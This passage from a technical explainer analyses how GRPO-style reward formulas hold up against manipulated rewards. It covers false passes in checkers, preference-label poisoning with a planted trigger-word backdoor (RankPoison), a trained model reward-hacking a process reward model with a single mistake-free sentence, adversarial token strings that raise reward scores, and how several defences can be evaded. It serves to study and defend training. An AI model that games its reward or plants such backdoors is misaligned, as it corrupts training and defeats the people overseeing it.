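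With κ at 1, bounded credit preserves more than half of the gap between the honest responses when the outlier is 10, compared with 7% under GRPO. But it barely reduces the advantage of the manipulated response. The attacker who stays below the cutoff gets 2.28 instead of 2.34. With κ at 0.3, that attacker gets only 1.63, not much more than an honest response with a reward of 0.8 would get. The trainer therefore has to know the normal scale of the rewards to choose κ well. If κ is too small, an excellent response earns hardly any more credit than a good one.

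Li, Tian and colleagues tested the reward formulas on 5,000 groups of 16 responses saved from an earlier training run. They shifted one reward in each group up or down by a fixed amount. The largest shift was 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved rewards.

| Formula | Growth in the scale | Share of the honest differences that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 27.4 times | 3.6% |
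| Robust reference only | 28.2 times | 3.5% |
| Robust reference and bounded credit | 1.9 times | 52% |

The robust reference moved by only 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 1.00 for the mean, but this did not help the honest responses because the outlier still inflated the scale. Nearly all the protection came from bounding the credit.

The attack was not adaptive, since it applied the same shifts to every group and took no account of the defence. The shifts were also very large compared with the spread within groups. Rewards had a standard deviation of 1.165 overall but only 0.165 within a typical group, so even the smallest shift tested, half the overall standard deviation, was about 3.5 times the spread within a typical group. An attacker trying to hide among ordinary rewards would use smaller shifts, and the calculation above suggests that bounded credit with κ at 1 does little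 against those.

The training results are also only indirect evidence, because nobody manipulated the rewards. On five maths benchmarks, the full method improved average accuracy by 4.0 percentage points over GSPO with a learned reward. The reward formula alone added 1.0 point, though it made no difference on one benchmark and slightly lowered accuracy on another. A separate change, which protects the calculation of response probabilities from unusual tokens, alone added 2.2 points.

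### Pass-or-fail rewards

Automatic checkers often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose six of eight responses to a prompt pass. The median is 1 and six of the eight distances from it are zero, so the MAD is zero and a MAD rule flags both failures. Dropping them leaves only equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens in a group of eight with any mix of passes and failures except an even split.

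| Method | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| MC-GRPO's formula | 0 | −1 divided by the tiny constant |
| Bounded credit, one block | 0.58 | −1.73 |

MC-GRPO always has this problem with two-valued rewards, because in a group with an odd number of responses, a majority always has the same reward. The majority gets an advantage of zero, so the model learns only from the minority, whose advantages are very large. With a constant of 0.0001, for example, each failure in the table has an advantage of −10,000. Kim used a two-valued reward for correct answers on one of the two maths datasets but did not report the constant. MC-GRPO still improved accuracy there, perhaps because the training software limited the size of each update or because an additional reward for formatting broke some ties.

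RoVR-GSPO avoids the problem of a zero MAD because it never divides by the MAD. When it corrects the median, it counts a tie as half above and half below, which keeps the reference from drifting when all the rewards are equal. For two-valued rewards in a single block, with the settings from the replay, its advantages exactly match GRPO's. This is because the formula gives the advantages a mean of zero and a root mean square of 1, and only one pair of numbers meets both conditions.

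Bounding each response's advantage does not protect against an attacker who makes the checker accept a wrong answer. Suppose all eight responses fail and the attacker changes one result to a pass. The false pass gets an advantage of √7, the highest possible. A genuine first success on a hard problem would get the same advantage, and the two cannot be distinguished by their rewards.

A formula from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, shows how much this single change matters. For k passes in a group of G, GRPO's update is

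√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction of the passes − average direction of the failures)

where a response's direction is the change in the model's parameters that would make it more likely fastest. The first factor is the group's standard deviation. It is zero if all the responses agree, so before the attack the model would have learned nothing from this group. With one false pass, it is 0.33, about two thirds of its largest possible value, and the whole update pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Dr. GRPO uses the square of the factor, so the false pass has 44% of the largest possible weight instead of 66%.

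Groups in which all the responses pass or all fail are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that they would make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of more than 215,000 problems. DAPO, another variant, generates more groups than it needs and discards these, but it would keep the group with the false pass because its responses no longer all fail. The best protection is a better checker, such as one that runs hidden tests on a program or compares a sample of its verdicts with an independent solution.

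### Flipped preference labels

An attacker can also corrupt a reward model before it scores anything. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response y beats response z is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

where r is the score. Wang, Wu and colleagues attacked these labels in *RLHFPoison* (2023). Their method, RankPoison, carefully selects pairs and swaps the preferred response with the rejected one, so that the reward model learns to favour longer answers. Language models trained with it wrote longer answers, which cost more to produce, without becoming noticeably less safe. The researchers also planted a backdoor that lengthened answers only when the question contained a trigger word.

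Each label records a choice between two responses, so a flipped label is not an outlier. A small share of flips can still introduce a consistent bias. Suppose people prefer the longer response in half of all pairs, and an attacker flips 5% of the labels, all in favour of the longer response. The longer response now wins 55% of the time, so the reward model learns to score it ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, higher.

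GRPO can turn this small bias into a strong signal. If a group contains four long and four short responses of equal quality, the poisoned model scores the long ones 0.20 higher, which gives them an advantage of 1 and the short ones −1. The robust z-scores all have an absolute value of 0.67, so no usual cutoff flags any of the responses. The trainer would have to check the labels instead of the rewards to find the attack, for example by asking trusted people to rejudge a random sample of the pairs.

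### Responses that exploit the reward model

Training can go wrong even when nobody has tampered with the reward model. It pushes the language model toward responses with high rewards, and some of these score well only because the reward model is mistaken. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. They used GRPO to train a small language model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward.

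With a reward model called Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a reward model from the Qwen family, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. This earned a high reward because the Qwen reward model scores a solution by its worst step, and the sentence contains no mistakes.

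The low accuracy alone is weak evidence, because a model this small would solve few AIME problems after any training. The gap between reward and accuracy is stronger evidence, as is a test on problems from the following year's competition. The average Skywork reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.64 after, then fell to 0.47 when Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. They attribute the lost 0.17, or 43% of the gain from training, to style.

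A MAD rule would not have stopped either failure. In the group of eight, an exploit with a reward of 0.9 has a robust z-score of 1.5 and an advantage of 1.75, so the rule does not flag it and training makes it more common. If it later accounts for six of the eight responses and the two honest ones score 0.5, the median is 0.9 and the MAD is zero, so the rule flags the honest responses. Once every response is the same sentence with a reward of 1.0, the rewards no longer differ, so the rule flags nothing and GRPO has no signal to move away from that sentence.

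Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the reward models directly, by searching for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions not used in the search. The same attack added only 0.06 for a larger Skywork model and failed against the Qwen model. But the Qwen model was the one that rewarded an empty sentence, so resistance to this attack was a poor guide to safety in training. The researchers recommend testing a reward model before use by training a policy against it, and combining its scores with checks of the final answer.

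### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Trainers usually try to prevent reward hacking with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's responses have moved from the original model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high reward with very little KL divergence, although their responses are no better than the original model's.

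A short calculation shows why. Suppose the original model produces a response with a mistaken reward above R with probability 1/R². A new policy behaves the same way, except that it produces such a response with probability 1/√R. This adds at least about √R to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

(1/√R) × ln(R^1.5)

When R is one million, the policy gains about 1,000 in reward for a KL divergence of 0.02, and larger values of R give more reward for less divergence. If the errors were normally distributed, rewards above R would be so rare that the KL divergence needed for each extra unit of reward would grow in proportion to R, and the penalty would eventually stop the policy from seeking more reward.

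An outlier rule helps here, at least at first, because a reward of a million stands out in any group and a screen could drop it. Even without a screen, GRPO would give it an advantage of at most 2.65 in a group of eight. But heavy-tailed rewards also produce many false alarms, and the rule starts to flag honest responses if the exploit becomes common. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so for now heavy tails are mainly a concern for future sources of reward.

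### Discounting fragile advantages

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign, rather than looking for unusual rewards. If a tiny change would be enough, training may be encouraging a bad response or discouraging a good one.

Most reward models turn a response into a list of features h and multiply them by a list of weights w. With Dr. GRPO's formula, the advantage is then w multiplied by the difference between the response's features and the group average. If the weights change by a distance of at most t, the advantage changes by at most t times the length of that difference. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is therefore

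radius = |advantage| / distance of the features from the group average

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − t/radius, where t is a chosen distance. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie 1 and 5 from the group average, so their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. If t is 0.2, the adjusted advantages are 0.3 and −0.5, so training encourages the typical response less and discourages the unusual one. In practice, the trainer sets t so that a chosen share of the advantages in each batch change sign.

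Ono and colleagues measured reward hacking by treating a stronger model's judgements as correct. The stronger model labelled the preference data for a weaker reward model, which was then used to train the language model. After training, the stronger model compared the language model's responses with responses written by people. The table includes three other defences. One is an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement. Another, BSPO, modifies the reward model to keep the policy close to familiar responses. The third, AdvPO, lowers rewards that are not well supported by the reward model's training data.

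| Task and model | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
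| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO performed best in five of the six settings and added almost nothing to the training time. On the instruction task, ordinary training made both models worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. Its advantage was largest with the smallest reward model and small on summaries with the 3-billion-parameter reward model. In the remaining setting, it did no better than Dr. GRPO and much worse than BSPO. Ono and colleagues tuned every method's hyperparameters using the true judge's verdicts, which people training real models could not do at this scale.

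The method still needs the KL penalty. With a very small penalty, the true quality of responses collapsed under both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO.

The method also does not protect against every kind of manipulation in this section. If an attacker changes a reward after the reward model has computed it, the false advantage is large while the features are ordinary, so the response has a large radius and looks especially trustworthy. Ono and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in that one large error can shift the group mean and flip the signs of the other responses' advantages. Flipped preference labels could be even harder to handle. The reward model in these experiments was weak, but its labels had not been manipulated. RankPoison flips labels so that the model learns a consistent preference for length, and small changes to the weights may not reverse a preference that the model has learned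 well.
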